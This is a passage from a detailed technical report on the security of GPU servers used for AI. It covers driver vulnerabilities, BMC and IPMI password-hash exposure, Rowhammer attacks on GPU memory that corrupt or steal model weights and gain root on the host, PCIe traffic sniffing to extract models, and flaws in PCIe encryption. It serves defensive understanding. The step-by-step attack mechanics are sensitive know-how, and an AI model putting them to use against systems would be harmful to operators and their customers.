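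The flaw affected NVIDIA's Tesla line of data-centre GPUs as well as its graphics cards. NVIDIA fixed it in versions 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01, one for each Linux driver branch it listed. OSG (2026), a consortium that links research computers at many institutions, warned its members that the Linux driver flaws appeared most relevant to them. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates-NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers and vGPU Software* (2026) also lists two high-severity flaws in UVM, the part of the Linux driver that manages memory shared by the CPU and GPU. An attacker could use them to stop a machine from working.

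On 30 September NVIDIA published a much longer list of flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 114, of which 98 were in the driver. NVIDIA rated 63 of the driver flaws high severity and 35 medium. The other 16 were in its vGPU software, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines. One of these 16, CVE-2026-47574, scored 9.9, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). It was in the vGPU manager for Linux, which runs on the host and serves all the virtual machines that share the GPU. Moving customers from containers to virtual machines gives each customer a separate kernel, but customers who share a GPU all depend on the same vGPU manager.

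The increase from 14 flaws in May to 114 in September may have come from NVIDIA searching harder, or from several researchers reporting their findings at about the same time, so it does not show that the driver became less safe. The lists also include flaws that affect only Windows, which matter little for Linux servers. The more practical difficulty for the operator of an AI cluster is that replacing the driver stops work on that machine, which is a reason to delay updates during a long training run.

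### Management controllers

Updating the operating system, the driver and the toolkit does not protect a server from attacks through its baseboard management controller (BMC), which works outside the operating system. An attacker who controls the BMC can start the server from a virtual disk or install new firmware, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove the attacker's access. In SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*, security executive Kevin Surace says that controlling a BMC is "close to gaining physical access to the server". The comparison has limits, since an attacker cannot use a BMC to attach a probe to a memory module, but controlling one gives a remote attacker powers that the host's own administrators may not have.

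In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium announced CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, which several server manufacturers use in their baseboard management controllers (BMCs). An attacker on the network could get in without a password by making the BMC treat a request as if it came from its own host. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. AMI released a fix, but each manufacturer then had to include it in its own firmware, and each operator had to install the update. In June, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list.

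The other discovery affected Supermicro's check on new BMC firmware, which should accept only images that carry the company's signature. The check used information inside the uploaded image to decide which parts to verify, so an attacker could rearrange an image to make the check examine genuine code while the BMC ran something else. Supermicro fixed one version of this flaw in January 2025. In September, the security company Binarly reported a way around that fix, CVE-2025-7937, and a related flaw, CVE-2025-6198, which also defeated the BMC's root of trust. An attacker first needs administrator access to the BMC, but anyone who has it, even briefly, could install firmware that stays on the server after the owner changes every password. Supermicro released fixes for these flaws too.

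No update can fully correct CVE-2013-4786, because the weakness is in the login rules of IPMI 2.0, a management protocol from 2004 that many BMCs use. When somebody starts to log in, the BMC replies with a code that it calculates from the account's password and values the other side already knows. An attacker can request this code once, then guess passwords on their own computer, calculating the code for each guess until one matches. The BMC receives no further login attempts, so it has nothing unusual to report. *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Dell's advice that the problem is inherent in the specification and has no patch.

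The strength of the password therefore decides how much protection remains. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that new Supermicro servers come with passwords of exactly ten capital letters, so the number of possibilities is

26¹⁰ ≈ 141 trillion.

Lava, an Israeli security company, estimated that eight GPUs could try every password of ten capital letters in about an hour, at some 39 billion guesses per second. Each additional random letter makes the search 26 times longer, so at the same speed a password of 16 random capital letters would take 26⁶ ≈ 309 million hours, or about 35,000 years. An operator can make the leaked code almost useless to an attacker by choosing a long random password, even though the BMC still sends the code to anyone who asks.

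Many operators have not done so. In May 2026, Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered IPMI requests from the public internet, and 24,650 of them sent the code before login. Lava estimated that about a third of the codes it collected could be cracked using public lists of common passwords or predictable factory formats. It also tested two servers at an American company that rents out GPU machines and permits such tests. The researchers recovered the passwords of both servers, which were still the factory ones. The company closed the access after they reported it.

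HD Moore, a founder of the security company runZero, presented a second survey in August. Kerner reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that the survey found about 51,000 devices responding to IPMI, of which 23,000 to 25,000 gave out a password code. The total differs from Lava's, but the number of devices that gave out the code is similar in both surveys.

Moore also announced 123 flaws in management controllers from eight suppliers, most of which had no patch at the time. Some let an attacker skip or reorder the steps of a login. In another case, Supermicro had added a fixed password to stop BMCs from giving out useful codes, but the password itself gave attackers a new way in. Before these discoveries, an attacker could get into about 12% of the BMCs that runZero sampled on its customers' internal networks without cracking a password. Afterwards the figure was about one in three, though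 the devices had not changed. RunZero sells tools for finding such devices, and its customers may not be typical, so the increase is more informative than the exact percentages. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) gave details of two kinds of flaw in OpenBMC, a shared open-source firmware that Supermicro's newest servers use. One lets an attacker bypass the login, and the other lets a user gain higher privileges.

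Firmware updates can fix mistakes like these in a particular BMC, but they don't change the IPMI login. Large installations put their BMCs on a separate network, which reduces the danger from both, but the separation can fail unnoticed. On many servers the host and the BMC share a network port, and Kerner explains that after a configuration error the BMC may obtain an address on whatever network that port is connected to. A dedicated BMC port, like the one on the DGX B300, makes that error easier to avoid, as long as it is connected to the management network.

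## Rowhammer in GPU memory

Rowhammer comes from the way memory chips store data, whereas the flaws in drivers and management controllers are mistakes in code that updates can fix. A program can change bits in someone else's memory just by reading its own repeatedly. Page tables do not prevent this, because each read is allowed. Researchers discovered the effect in host memory more than ten years ago. In 2025 and 2026, five projects showed that it also works on some NVIDIA GPUs. Chris Lin of the University of Toronto was the first author of three of them.

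### How repeated access changes a bit

Hosts and GPUs both use DRAM, which stores each bit as electrical charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors are arranged in rows, which are grouped into banks. To read anything, the chip has to activate a whole row, which copies the row into a buffer that the bank's rows share. Each activation makes a little charge leak from the neighbouring rows. Charge also leaks on its own, so the memory refreshes every row at regular intervals. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a capacitor in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit changes.

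The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as memory cells have become smaller. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory tests that needed 139,000 activations on DDR3, an older type of host memory, but only about 10,000 on its successor, DDR4. Manufacturers responded by building a defence into the memory chip that detects rows activated unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows at once, and attackers have repeatedly overwhelmed it by activating many other rows as decoys.

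GPUs looked like harder targets than CPUs. A GPU takes about 300 nanoseconds to read from its memory, around four times as long as a CPU, so a simple attack program cannot activate rows quickly. On the RTX A6000 workstation card, one such program made about 90,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, and it had to divide them among many rows to get past the built-in defence. GPU memory is also refreshed more often, with each row refreshed about every 23 milliseconds on the A6000, compared with every 32 to 64 milliseconds in typical host memory.

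Attackers also need to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows. NVIDIA does not publish this layout, and it hides physical addresses even from a machine's administrator.

Lin and colleagues overcame the first obstacle with the GPU's main strength, which is running many threads at once. While one thread waits for its data, others can send requests. The memory can accept a new activation in the same bank about every 45 nanoseconds, so the most it could do in 32 milliseconds is

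32 ms / 45 ns ≈ 711,000.

The team reached about 620,000 with parallel threads. They worked out the memory layout from timing, because switching between two rows of the same bank takes measurably longer than reading from one row.

### GPUHammer and the accuracy of models

GPUHammer tested three GPUs with error correction off, spending 30 hours on each of four banks per GPU. It found eight bits that could be flipped on the A6000, with at least one in each bank tested. The easiest to flip needed about 12,300 activations. It found none on a laptop RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e.

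Eight bits are very few on a card with 48 gigabytes of memory, but a single bit can ruin a model if it is in the wrong place. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. For ordinary values, the size of the weight is

2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

The highest bit of the exponent adds 16 to e, so changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which then dominates the calculations that use it.

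The team tried this on five image-recognition models. Two of the four bits they could flip fell on the highest exponent bit, and flipping either one reduced every model's accuracy, which had been as high as 80%, to about 0.1% or less. The other two fell in the fraction, and flipping them lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The attacker in this experiment took turns on the GPU with the victim. The victim's software used a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which helped the attacker place the victim's weights in vulnerable memory. The attacker could not choose which weight to damage, so the team made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. On average, the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy after eight attempts.

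An owner who tests the model would quickly notice such a loss. The attack changes only the copy in GPU memory, so reloading the weights from an undamaged file would repair them. But the experiment showed that an ordinary user could change another user's data on a GPU without relying on a bug in the driver.

### Changing the GPU's page tables

GPU page tables are stored in the same vulnerable memory as model weights, and they are a more valuable target. Three projects attacked them in 2026.

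In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues set out to improve on GPUHammer's eight bit flips. They found the equivalent of 758 per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. GeForge, by a separate team, found 18. Most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs tested were vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026) and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) both report that the GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks gave the attacker full control of the host's memory, but only with the IOMMU off. With the IOMMU off, a GPU can reach any host memory, so an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables needs no further flaw in the host. The IOMMU is often off. Schneier on Security notes that it is off by default in the machine's start-up firmware settings, and operators who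 let network cards read GPU memory directly have to disable or bypass it.

GPUBreach, the third project, also worked with the IOMMU on. Its first stage takes control of the GPU's memory. Changing one binary digit of the physical page number in a page-table entry makes the entry point somewhere else. If the digits are counted from zero at the right, digit k changes the number by 2^k. With pages of 4,096 bytes, changing digit 12 therefore moves the address by

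2¹² × 4,096 bytes = 16 megabytes.

The attacker changes an entry in their own page table so that it points to another part of that same table. Their program can then edit the table like ordinary data and add any page in the GPU's memory to it. The GPU's memory management unit still works correctly, but it checks each access against a table that the attacker has written.

Lin and colleagues found 34 bits that Rowhammer could flip in six memory banks of an A6000 GPU, and nine of them were in positions an attacker could use. Finding each usable bit took about three hours on average. Once the attacker had one, taking control of the GPU's memory took 17 seconds on average.

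In one demonstration, the attacker used this control to steal secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The secret key is in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds at a time, while copying the whole memory takes over ten seconds. The attacker therefore first narrowed the search to about a hundred pages, then read those pages when the victim started a new key exchange. This recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 exchanges.

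Model weights are easier to steal because they stay in memory as long as the model runs. The team copied about 16 gigabytes of a language model's weights in roughly a minute and a half. By comparing simple statistics of the copied layers with those of public models, they could tell which of four model families the model came from, even after further training. They completed the difficult step of getting the weights out of another user's memory, but did not rebuild a working model from the copy.

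They also attacked the code that runs models. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the matrix calculations that most models depend on, contains more than 5,000 branches (instructions that decide which code runs next). Changing branches at random for 24 hours achieved nothing, but a systematic search found one that every tested model needed in under two hours. Disabling it reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 possible categories. The models' answers still looked valid, and their running time changed by less than 7%.

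Lin and colleagues call this attack stealthy because a check of the weights would find nothing wrong, and users cannot normally inspect the code in GPU memory. Anyone who measured the model's accuracy would easily notice the loss, so the attack mainly hides the cause.

The reviewers who accepted the paper thought that demonstrating key theft and model damage added little, since an attacker who can read and write all of the GPU's memory can obviously do both. They also noted that the team had produced real bit flips and a complete attack on only one GPU.

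### From the GPU to the host

The second stage of GPUBreach uses the areas of host memory that the driver has opened to the GPU. The GPU's system processor and memory management unit write messages for the driver there, such as error reports. The driver's developers assumed that only those two components would write there. But an attacker who can edit the GPU's page tables can point an entry at host memory, so that ordinary GPU code can access the same areas.

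Lin and colleagues read the driver's source code and found dozens of places where it uses such values without checking them. NVIDIA included some checks in the version that developers use for debugging but left them out of the released driver.

The most useful flaw was in how the driver handled a message's length. The driver copies each incoming message into a space that holds at most 16 blocks, and the message itself specifies how many blocks it has. When the attacker increased that number, the driver copied too much and overwrote its own data next to that space, including the address it would write to next. The attacker could then make the driver write a chosen value to any address in the kernel, and used this ability to change the record of which user was running the attack program. This gave the program a root shell, which is a command line with full administrator rights.

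The IOMMU worked as intended, because the GPU wrote only to permitted memory and the driver made the forbidden write. Thunderclap's similar attack on macOS needed someone to plug special hardware into the machine, while GPUBreach needs only an ordinary account.

The attack also requires error correction to be off and the attacker to already know where certain data is in the kernel's memory. Lin and colleagues assume the attacker could learn this through known side channels. After the attack, the GPU stops working until someone resets it, but the host continues to run.

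The host stage does not depend on the type of GPU memory. The team confirmed that it works on a range of driver versions up to 580.95.05, the one they used for the main tests. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, where they found no bits they could flip and simulated the flip instead. Any other way of taking over the GPU's page tables would therefore put the same driver at risk.

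Software could block this stage on existing cards. The driver could copy each message to memory the GPU cannot access, then check the values before using them. NVIDIA could also make the first stage harder by keeping page tables away from users' data, so that no user's rows are next to them. The team reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. Google, which had also received the report, paid the team a $600 reward.

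### What error correction can and cannot repair

NVIDIA's main advice for defending against Rowhammer is to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). The ECC in these cards corrects one changed bit in a group and detects two. A much simpler code shows why ECC of this kind fails when three bits change. Suppose a memory stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111.

| Changed bits | What the memory holds instead of 0000 | What the code does |
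|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000, because only one digit differs from it |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error it cannot correct, because 0000 and 1111 are equally close |
| Three | 0111 | "Corrects" the data to 1111, because only one digit differs from that |

After three changes, the data are wrong and the memory counts the event as a successful repair. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

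Real codes need far fewer extra bits. NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues inferred from their GPUThor experiments that the A6000 protects each group of 16 bytes with one extra byte. When three bits changed in the same group, the card recorded a corrected error, but its ECC had changed a fourth bit.

The extra bytes take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. ECC also slows the card down. GPUHammer measured a loss of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs and up to 12% in memory bandwidth. For these reasons, many systems with GDDR memory leave ECC off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. For the GPUThor tests, they rented cards on which customers could not turn it on.

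In 2025, Lin and colleagues concluded that ECC could stop GPUHammer with reasonable overhead. ECC could also stop GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, because these attacks flipped bits so rarely that two flips in the same 16 bytes were very unlikely.

### GPUThor

GPUThor made bit flips much more common. Lin and colleagues studied how NVIDIA GPUs merge memory requests and how often the memory's built-in defence acts, and used this to activate the aggressor rows far more often. They tested each of four banks on four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, for 24 hours. With ECC off, they found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The highest figure is about two-thirds of the 550,000 that an earlier attack had reached in DDR4 host memory.

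| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | Control of the host | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Not attempted | Yes |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | With the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Even with the IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | With the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Even with the IOMMU on | No |

The teams' tests differed in length and in the banks they covered, so small differences between their figures mean little. But the GPUThor team also ran GPUHammer's method on their own A6000. GPUHammer's method found 22 bit flips in four banks, while GPUThor's found 57,247, also in four banks.

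Attacks also became faster. On the A6000 with ECC off, finding a usable bit and then taking over the page tables took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method and about a minute with GPUThor.

More bit flips also make it much more likely that two will fall in the same 16-byte group. If N flips land at random among G groups, the expected number of pairs is approximately

N²/(2G).

The four banks tested on the A5000, the most vulnerable card, contain about 16.8 million groups. GPUThor found 94,389 bit flips in them, so the formula predicts

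94,389² / (2 × 16,777,216) ≈ 266

pairs. The team found 306 groups with two flips, so chance explains most of them. GPUHammer's method found 658 flips on the same card, for which the formula gives only 0.013 pairs. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, 143 times as many flips produced about 20,000 times as many expected pairs. This is why ECC was a good defence against the earlier attacks and a poor one against GPUThor.

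Across all four cards, the team found 387 groups with two changed bits and two groups with three, both on the A5000.

These counts come from cards with ECC off, so they only indicate how many errors ECC would have had to handle. The team could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they had in their own laboratory. Across four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, or about one per hour, and one case of silent data corruption. They estimate that an A5000 would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes.

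On these cards, an uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU, and the GPU cannot be used again until someone resets it. The team takes 0.3 hours as the average repair time in a cloud, from earlier research. If an error occurs about 1.02 hours after each repair, the share of time lost is

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%,

or about five and a half hours a day. A user who wants to disrupt other people's work could therefore do so even with ECC on, although a GPU that fails every hour would soon attract attention.

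ECC also did not stop the attacker from gaining control of the host. The silent error was the easiest to exploit, because the GPU kept using the changed page-table entry and no program crashed. The team could then repeat GPUBreach's second stage with the IOMMU on.

The uncorrectable errors also helped the attacker, because the GPU lets running programs continue for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one. During that time, the programs can use the damaged page table. Ten milliseconds is too short for GPUBreach's attack on the driver, but with the IOMMU off the attacker can change the host's memory directly, which took less than a millisecond. The attacker's program on the host keeps its administrator rights after the GPU stops. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in positions that would allow this attack.

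ECC still makes the attack much harder. Finding suitable bits without triggering errors took about four days on the A6000, compared with less than a minute with ECC off. If the IOMMU is also active, the attacker needs a silent error, and the team found only one in the four banks they tested. Before finding one, the attacker causes many corrected errors, which an administrator can watch for. The card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections, but a sudden rise on one GPU would still be a good reason to investigate.

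The team told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a security notice.

A complete repair would require hardware changes. Newer memory standards include a counter for each row's activations, so that the chip can refresh neighbouring rows before the count becomes dangerous. A GPU could also store a cryptographic check value with each page-table entry and reject any entry that no longer matches. Owners cannot add either to a card they already have. They can turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, and avoid sharing a vulnerable card with people they don't trust, though this does not protect the host from a malicious program.

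### The evidence for HBM and GDDR7

All the successful attacks were on cards with GDDR6, not HBM. GPUThor found no bit flips on an A30, a data-centre card with HBM2, and GPUHammer had found none on the A100. Tom's Hardware reports that tests on cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 were also unsuccessful.

GDDR6 alone does not make a card vulnerable either. GPUThor found no bit flips on several newer GDDR6 cards, including the L4 and L40, or on the older A10, which uses the same GPU chip design as the A6000. The researchers suspect that the memory in these cards has a different built-in defence or may not be vulnerable at all.

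These negative results are much weaker evidence than the positive ones. The team tested one gigabyte of memory on each additional card, using a method they had developed for the A4000 to A6000 series. An attack that fails on another type of memory may only need adjusting. Findings can also change quickly, as the number of known bit flips on the A6000 rose from eight to more than 57,000 in about a year, with no change to the hardware.

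HBM is also vulnerable to Rowhammer in principle. Researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 by connecting the chips to special test equipment, and Lin and colleagues estimate that this takes about 20,000 activations, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. Test equipment gives researchers direct control of the memory, whereas an attacker on a real GPU would have to reach that number through the GPU's own memory system and get past any defence in the chip.

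HBM3, GDDR7 and the A100's HBM2e also have ECC built into the memory chips. This can hide single bit flips from both attackers and researchers, so a test that finds no flips may have caused some that the chip then corrected. As with the A6000's ECC, several flips in one group of bits could still go uncorrected. Attacks on DDR5 host memory have already succeeded despite this kind of ECC.

According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's security notice on Rowhammer suggests that several GPU generations may be affected, including the newer Hopper and Blackwell, which are used in data centres. Server GPUs since the A100 can limit an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which makes it harder for one user to stop everyone else's work. But Lin and colleagues point out that this does not help against silent errors, which the GPU never detects.

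Dividing a GPU among customers may give some protection. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels, so their data never share a bank. The GPUHammer team expected this to prevent one customer from changing another's data. But the GPUBreach attacker begins by changing their own page table, and Lin and colleagues list the feature's effect on that attack as unknown.

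## Encryption on the links between devices

Someone who can open a server can reach its data without Rowhammer by intercepting it as it travels between chips. An ordinary PCIe link carries data unencrypted, including a model's weights as they move from the host to the GPU.

### Stealing a model from PCIe traffic

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) considers a company that sells its AI model inside a device, such as a surveillance system, and charges a licence fee. The customer has the device on its own premises and may want to keep the model without paying. The paper assumes that secure boot, disk encryption and a TEE protect the host, and that nobody else uses the GPU. The customer can still place a PCIe analyser, a test instrument, between the host and the GPU and record all the traffic between them.

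Interpreting the recorded traffic was much harder than capturing it. The GPU exchanged millions of packets to process one image, and only 1% to 2% of them were useful for rebuilding the model. Many arrived out of order, and NVIDIA does not document its GPU commands. The team therefore first ran known models to build a database that linked each GPU program to a type of layer. During the attack, they put the packets in order, picked out the commands that copied data or started a GPU program, and looked up the programs in the database.

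They tested three image-recognition models on three NVIDIA graphics cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. Rebuilding a model took 5 to 17 minutes. The copies had the same structure and weights as the originals, and exactly the same accuracy on 10,000 test images. Lin and colleagues did not show this for the model they copied in GPUBreach.

All three models were small and ran on one GPU. An attacker would probably have to record traffic on several links at once to steal a model divided among eight GPUs. But an unencrypted link is no safer when the model is larger, and protecting the two ends separately did not help in this case.

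### How PCIe encryption works

PCIe encrypts traffic between devices using Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), an extension first added to version 5.0 of the standard. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), IDE uses AES-GCM to keep packets secret, detect changes and reject old packets that someone resends.

AES is a standard cipher. The sender uses it to turn a secret key and a counter into a random-looking string of bits, k. To encrypt the data p, the sender calculates

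c = p ⊕ k,

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The receiver has the same key and counter, so it can produce the same k and recover the data, because c ⊕ k = p.

The same k must never encrypt two packets. If it did, an eavesdropper could combine the encrypted packets and get

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂,

which no longer contains k and shows exactly where the two original packets differ. The counter prevents this by changing with every packet.

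Encryption alone does not stop tampering, since flipping a bit of the ciphertext c flips the same bit of the plaintext p. The GCM part of the method therefore adds a check value, which the sender calculates from the packet and the key. In IDE the check value is 96 bits long, so an attacker who guesses it at random has about a one in 2⁹⁶ chance of being right, or one in 8 × 10²⁸. The check value also depends on the counter, so if an attacker records a packet and resends it later, the check fails because the receiver's counter has advanced.

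IDE keeps separate counters for writes, read requests and the answers to read requests because PCIe sometimes lets one kind of packet overtake another, for example when a write would otherwise be stuck behind reads that cannot proceed. With a single counter, the receiver would treat the reordering as an attack.

Packets often pass through switches. Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* explains that with one type of IDE connection, the "selective stream", switches forward packets unchanged, without decrypting them. The switches still need to see a packet's destination to forward it, so an eavesdropper can see where packets go, as well as their size and timing, but not the data.

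### Giving a device to a protected virtual machine

IDE only protects packets between two components. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) determines which virtual machine a device works for. It covers how a confidential virtual machine establishes trust in a device, how the two secure the path between them, and how the host attaches and detaches the device. The host's ordinary software still requests these steps, but it is not trusted to carry them out correctly, so a small protected module supervises it. On Intel servers, this module is part of TDX.

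Intel (2023) puts authentication first, followed by encryption and then assignment. A full cycle looks like this:

1. The protected module checks the device's certificate and the measurements of its firmware, much as a remote customer checks a server.
2. The module and the device agree on keys and turn on IDE.
3. The device locks its configuration, so the host can no longer change, for example, which addresses it responds to.
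4. The virtual machine examines a report of the locked configuration. If it accepts the device, the device starts work and gains access to the virtual machine's private memory.
5. The device reads and writes that memory directly. If something changes a locked setting, the device enters an error state and stops serving the virtual machine.
6. When the virtual machine has finished, the device stops, erases that machine's data and unlocks its configuration.
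7. The host can now offer the device to another virtual machine, which starts again with its own checks.

A device can also present itself as several virtual devices, each serving a different virtual machine. One physical link may then carry several customers' packets at once, and the hardware has to track which customer each packet belongs to.

### Three flaws in the rules

In December 2025, PCI-SIG, the consortium that maintains PCIe, disclosed three flaws in the specifications for IDE and TDISP. Intel employees had found them.

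An attacker does not need the encryption key for any of them. In each of the simplified examples below, the attacker only delays packets.

**CVE-2025-9612: a read overtakes a write.** Under the ordinary PCIe rules, a read must not finish before an earlier write to the same address, as Intel's *Arria V Avalon-ST Interface for PCIe Solutions User Guide* (2020) explains. According to AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025), IDE's specification gave too little guidance on packet order, so an attacker could rearrange encrypted packets unnoticed. Suppose an address in host memory contains the number 5:

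1. The GPU sends a write that changes the 5 to a 9. It is write number 41.
2. The GPU then sends a request to read the same address. It is read number 17.
3. The attacker holds back the write and lets the read through.
4. The host was expecting read number 17 and finds the check value correct, so it answers with 5.
5. The attacker releases the write, which the host also accepts.

The GPU now uses a number it had already replaced. If that number indicated which of two memory areas held the latest data, the GPU would use the wrong area.

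IDE had a mechanism to enforce the order between reads and writes. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* says this mechanism had a limitation that let reads pass writes "in certain circumstances", and that an updated specification adds a fix called IDE Escort.

**CVE-2025-9613: an answer reaches the wrong request.** Every read request carries a short number, called a tag, and its answer carries the same tag. Zhu and colleagues used these tags to match requests and answers in their recordings, and the hardware uses them in the same way. If no answer arrives in time, the requester gives up and can use the tag again. The specification did not say clearly enough how to do this safely while the first answer might still be on its way. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU119816 Insufficient technical documentation in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification* (2025) describes the sequence, which could look like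 this on a GPU with two customers:

| Step | On the link | State of tag 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The GPU requests data for customer A | Waiting for A's data |
| 2 | The attacker delays the answer until the GPU gives up | Free |
| 3 | The GPU requests data for customer B | Waiting for B's data |
| 4 | The attacker releases A's answer | Received, and treated as B's data |

Customer B's program receives customer A's data, which breaches confidentiality for A and integrity for B. Intel attributes this flaw to a gap in TDISP and says the updated specification contains new guidance for manufacturers. One safe rule would be not to reuse a tag until late answers to it can no longer arrive.

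**CVE-2025-9614** lets an attacker deliver one customer's write after the host has reassigned the device to another customer. A write needs no reply, so the sender may not know whether it has arrived. Suppose a GPU working for customer A sends a write to store some of A's data at address 500, and the attacker holds back that write and any behind it. The host then reassigns the GPU to customer B. If the link keeps the same key and nobody clears the old packets from it, the delayed write is still valid when the attacker releases it. The host treats it as B's write and stores A's data at address 500 of B's memory.

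AMD describes the missing rule as insufficient guidance on changing keys and clearing the link when a device changes owner. Changing the key could stop the attack in this example because the old write would then fail its check. Clearing the link could also stop it, because the host would wait for all of A's writes to arrive before reassigning the GPU. Intel again points to new guidance in the updated specification.

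None of these attacks breaks AES-GCM, and a longer key would not have prevented them. A correct check value proves that somebody with the key made the packet and that nobody has changed it since, but it proves that the packet still belongs to the current request or customer only if the designers build that information into the key, the counter or the packet itself. IDE's designers did this for simple replays, so resending an old packet fails, but they did not cover these three cases.

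CERT/CC also warns that operating systems and applications may not detect the attacks, because IDE works at a lower level than they do. It says PCI-SIG has drafted a change to PCIe 7.0, the "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement", which will become part of versions 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can also apply it to existing 5.x systems. For version 6.0, CERT/CC tells manufacturers to follow a separate correction, Erratum #1.

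### How serious the flaws are

AMD rates the severity of each flaw at 1.8 out of 10, which counts as low. CISA rated the first one 5.1, or medium, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025). Part of the difference arises because AMD used version 4.0 of the common scoring system and CISA used version 3.1. Intel (2025) published scores under both versions, 1.8 under 4.0 and 3.0 under 3.1, so the disagreement under version 3.1 is between 3.0 and 5.1.

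For flaws like these, version 3.1 adds a number for the possible harm to a number for how easy the attack is, then rounds up to one decimal place. Intel and CISA agree on the harm, which comes to 2.514. For ease, the formula multiplies 8.22 by four factors, which stand for the attacker's location, the difficulty of the attack, the privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. Intel assumed a difficult attack by somebody with high privileges:

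8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.27 × 0.85 ≈ 0.457.

CISA assumed an easy attack that needs no privileges:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.515.

The totals are 2.971 and 5.029, which round up to 3.0 and 5.1.

CISA assumed that an attacker could reach the tag flaw over a network, which raises the score to 6.5 (GCVE, *CVE-2025-9613*, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's description, in which the attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe connection. Intel's assumptions fit the published descriptions better. CISA recorded no known attacks using either flaw.

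A low score can still mislead people who use confidential computing. The formula treats the need for administrator rights on the host as a high barrier, but a TEE is supposed to withstand an operator who already has them. The Hacker News quotes PCI-SIG's warning that an adversary could "breach isolation between trusted execution environments". That changes little for the owner of an ordinary server, but it matters much more to a customer who rents a confidential virtual machine because they don't trust the operator.

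### Which products have fixes

CERT/CC asked 25 organisations about the flaws. Intel and AMD confirmed that they were affected, while NVIDIA, Dell, F5 and Keysight said they were not. CERT/CC lists the status of the other 19, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as unknown. As of September 2026, its note still carried its original date.

NVIDIA did not publish a reason for its answer. Its GPUs usually connect to Intel or AMD processors, and a link's security depends on both ends, so the connection could still be vulnerable even if the GPU is unaffected.

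AMD believes the flaws may affect its EPYC 9005 server processors. It promised more details, but its notice still listed no fix in June 2026. Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with performance cores and some related chips as affected. As an additional protection against the delayed writes, it recommends updating to the first production release of TDX Connect, its version of TDISP, which it expected to come with version 2.1 of the TDX module. TDX Connect was therefore not yet in production when the flaws became public, so probably few customers depended on it.

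Neither company's notice names a processor in which all three flaws are corrected. Each manufacturer still has to change its firmware or hardware to follow an updated specification. A customer who relies on IDE today should ask the supplier whether a particular server implements the corrections, because a server can support IDE without them.

### Links between accelerators

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, introduced in 2022, encrypt data sent to and from the host over PCIe, but not data sent between GPUs over NVLink, even when several GPUs serve one confidential virtual machine. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections inside the server could therefore read gradients and other intermediate results.

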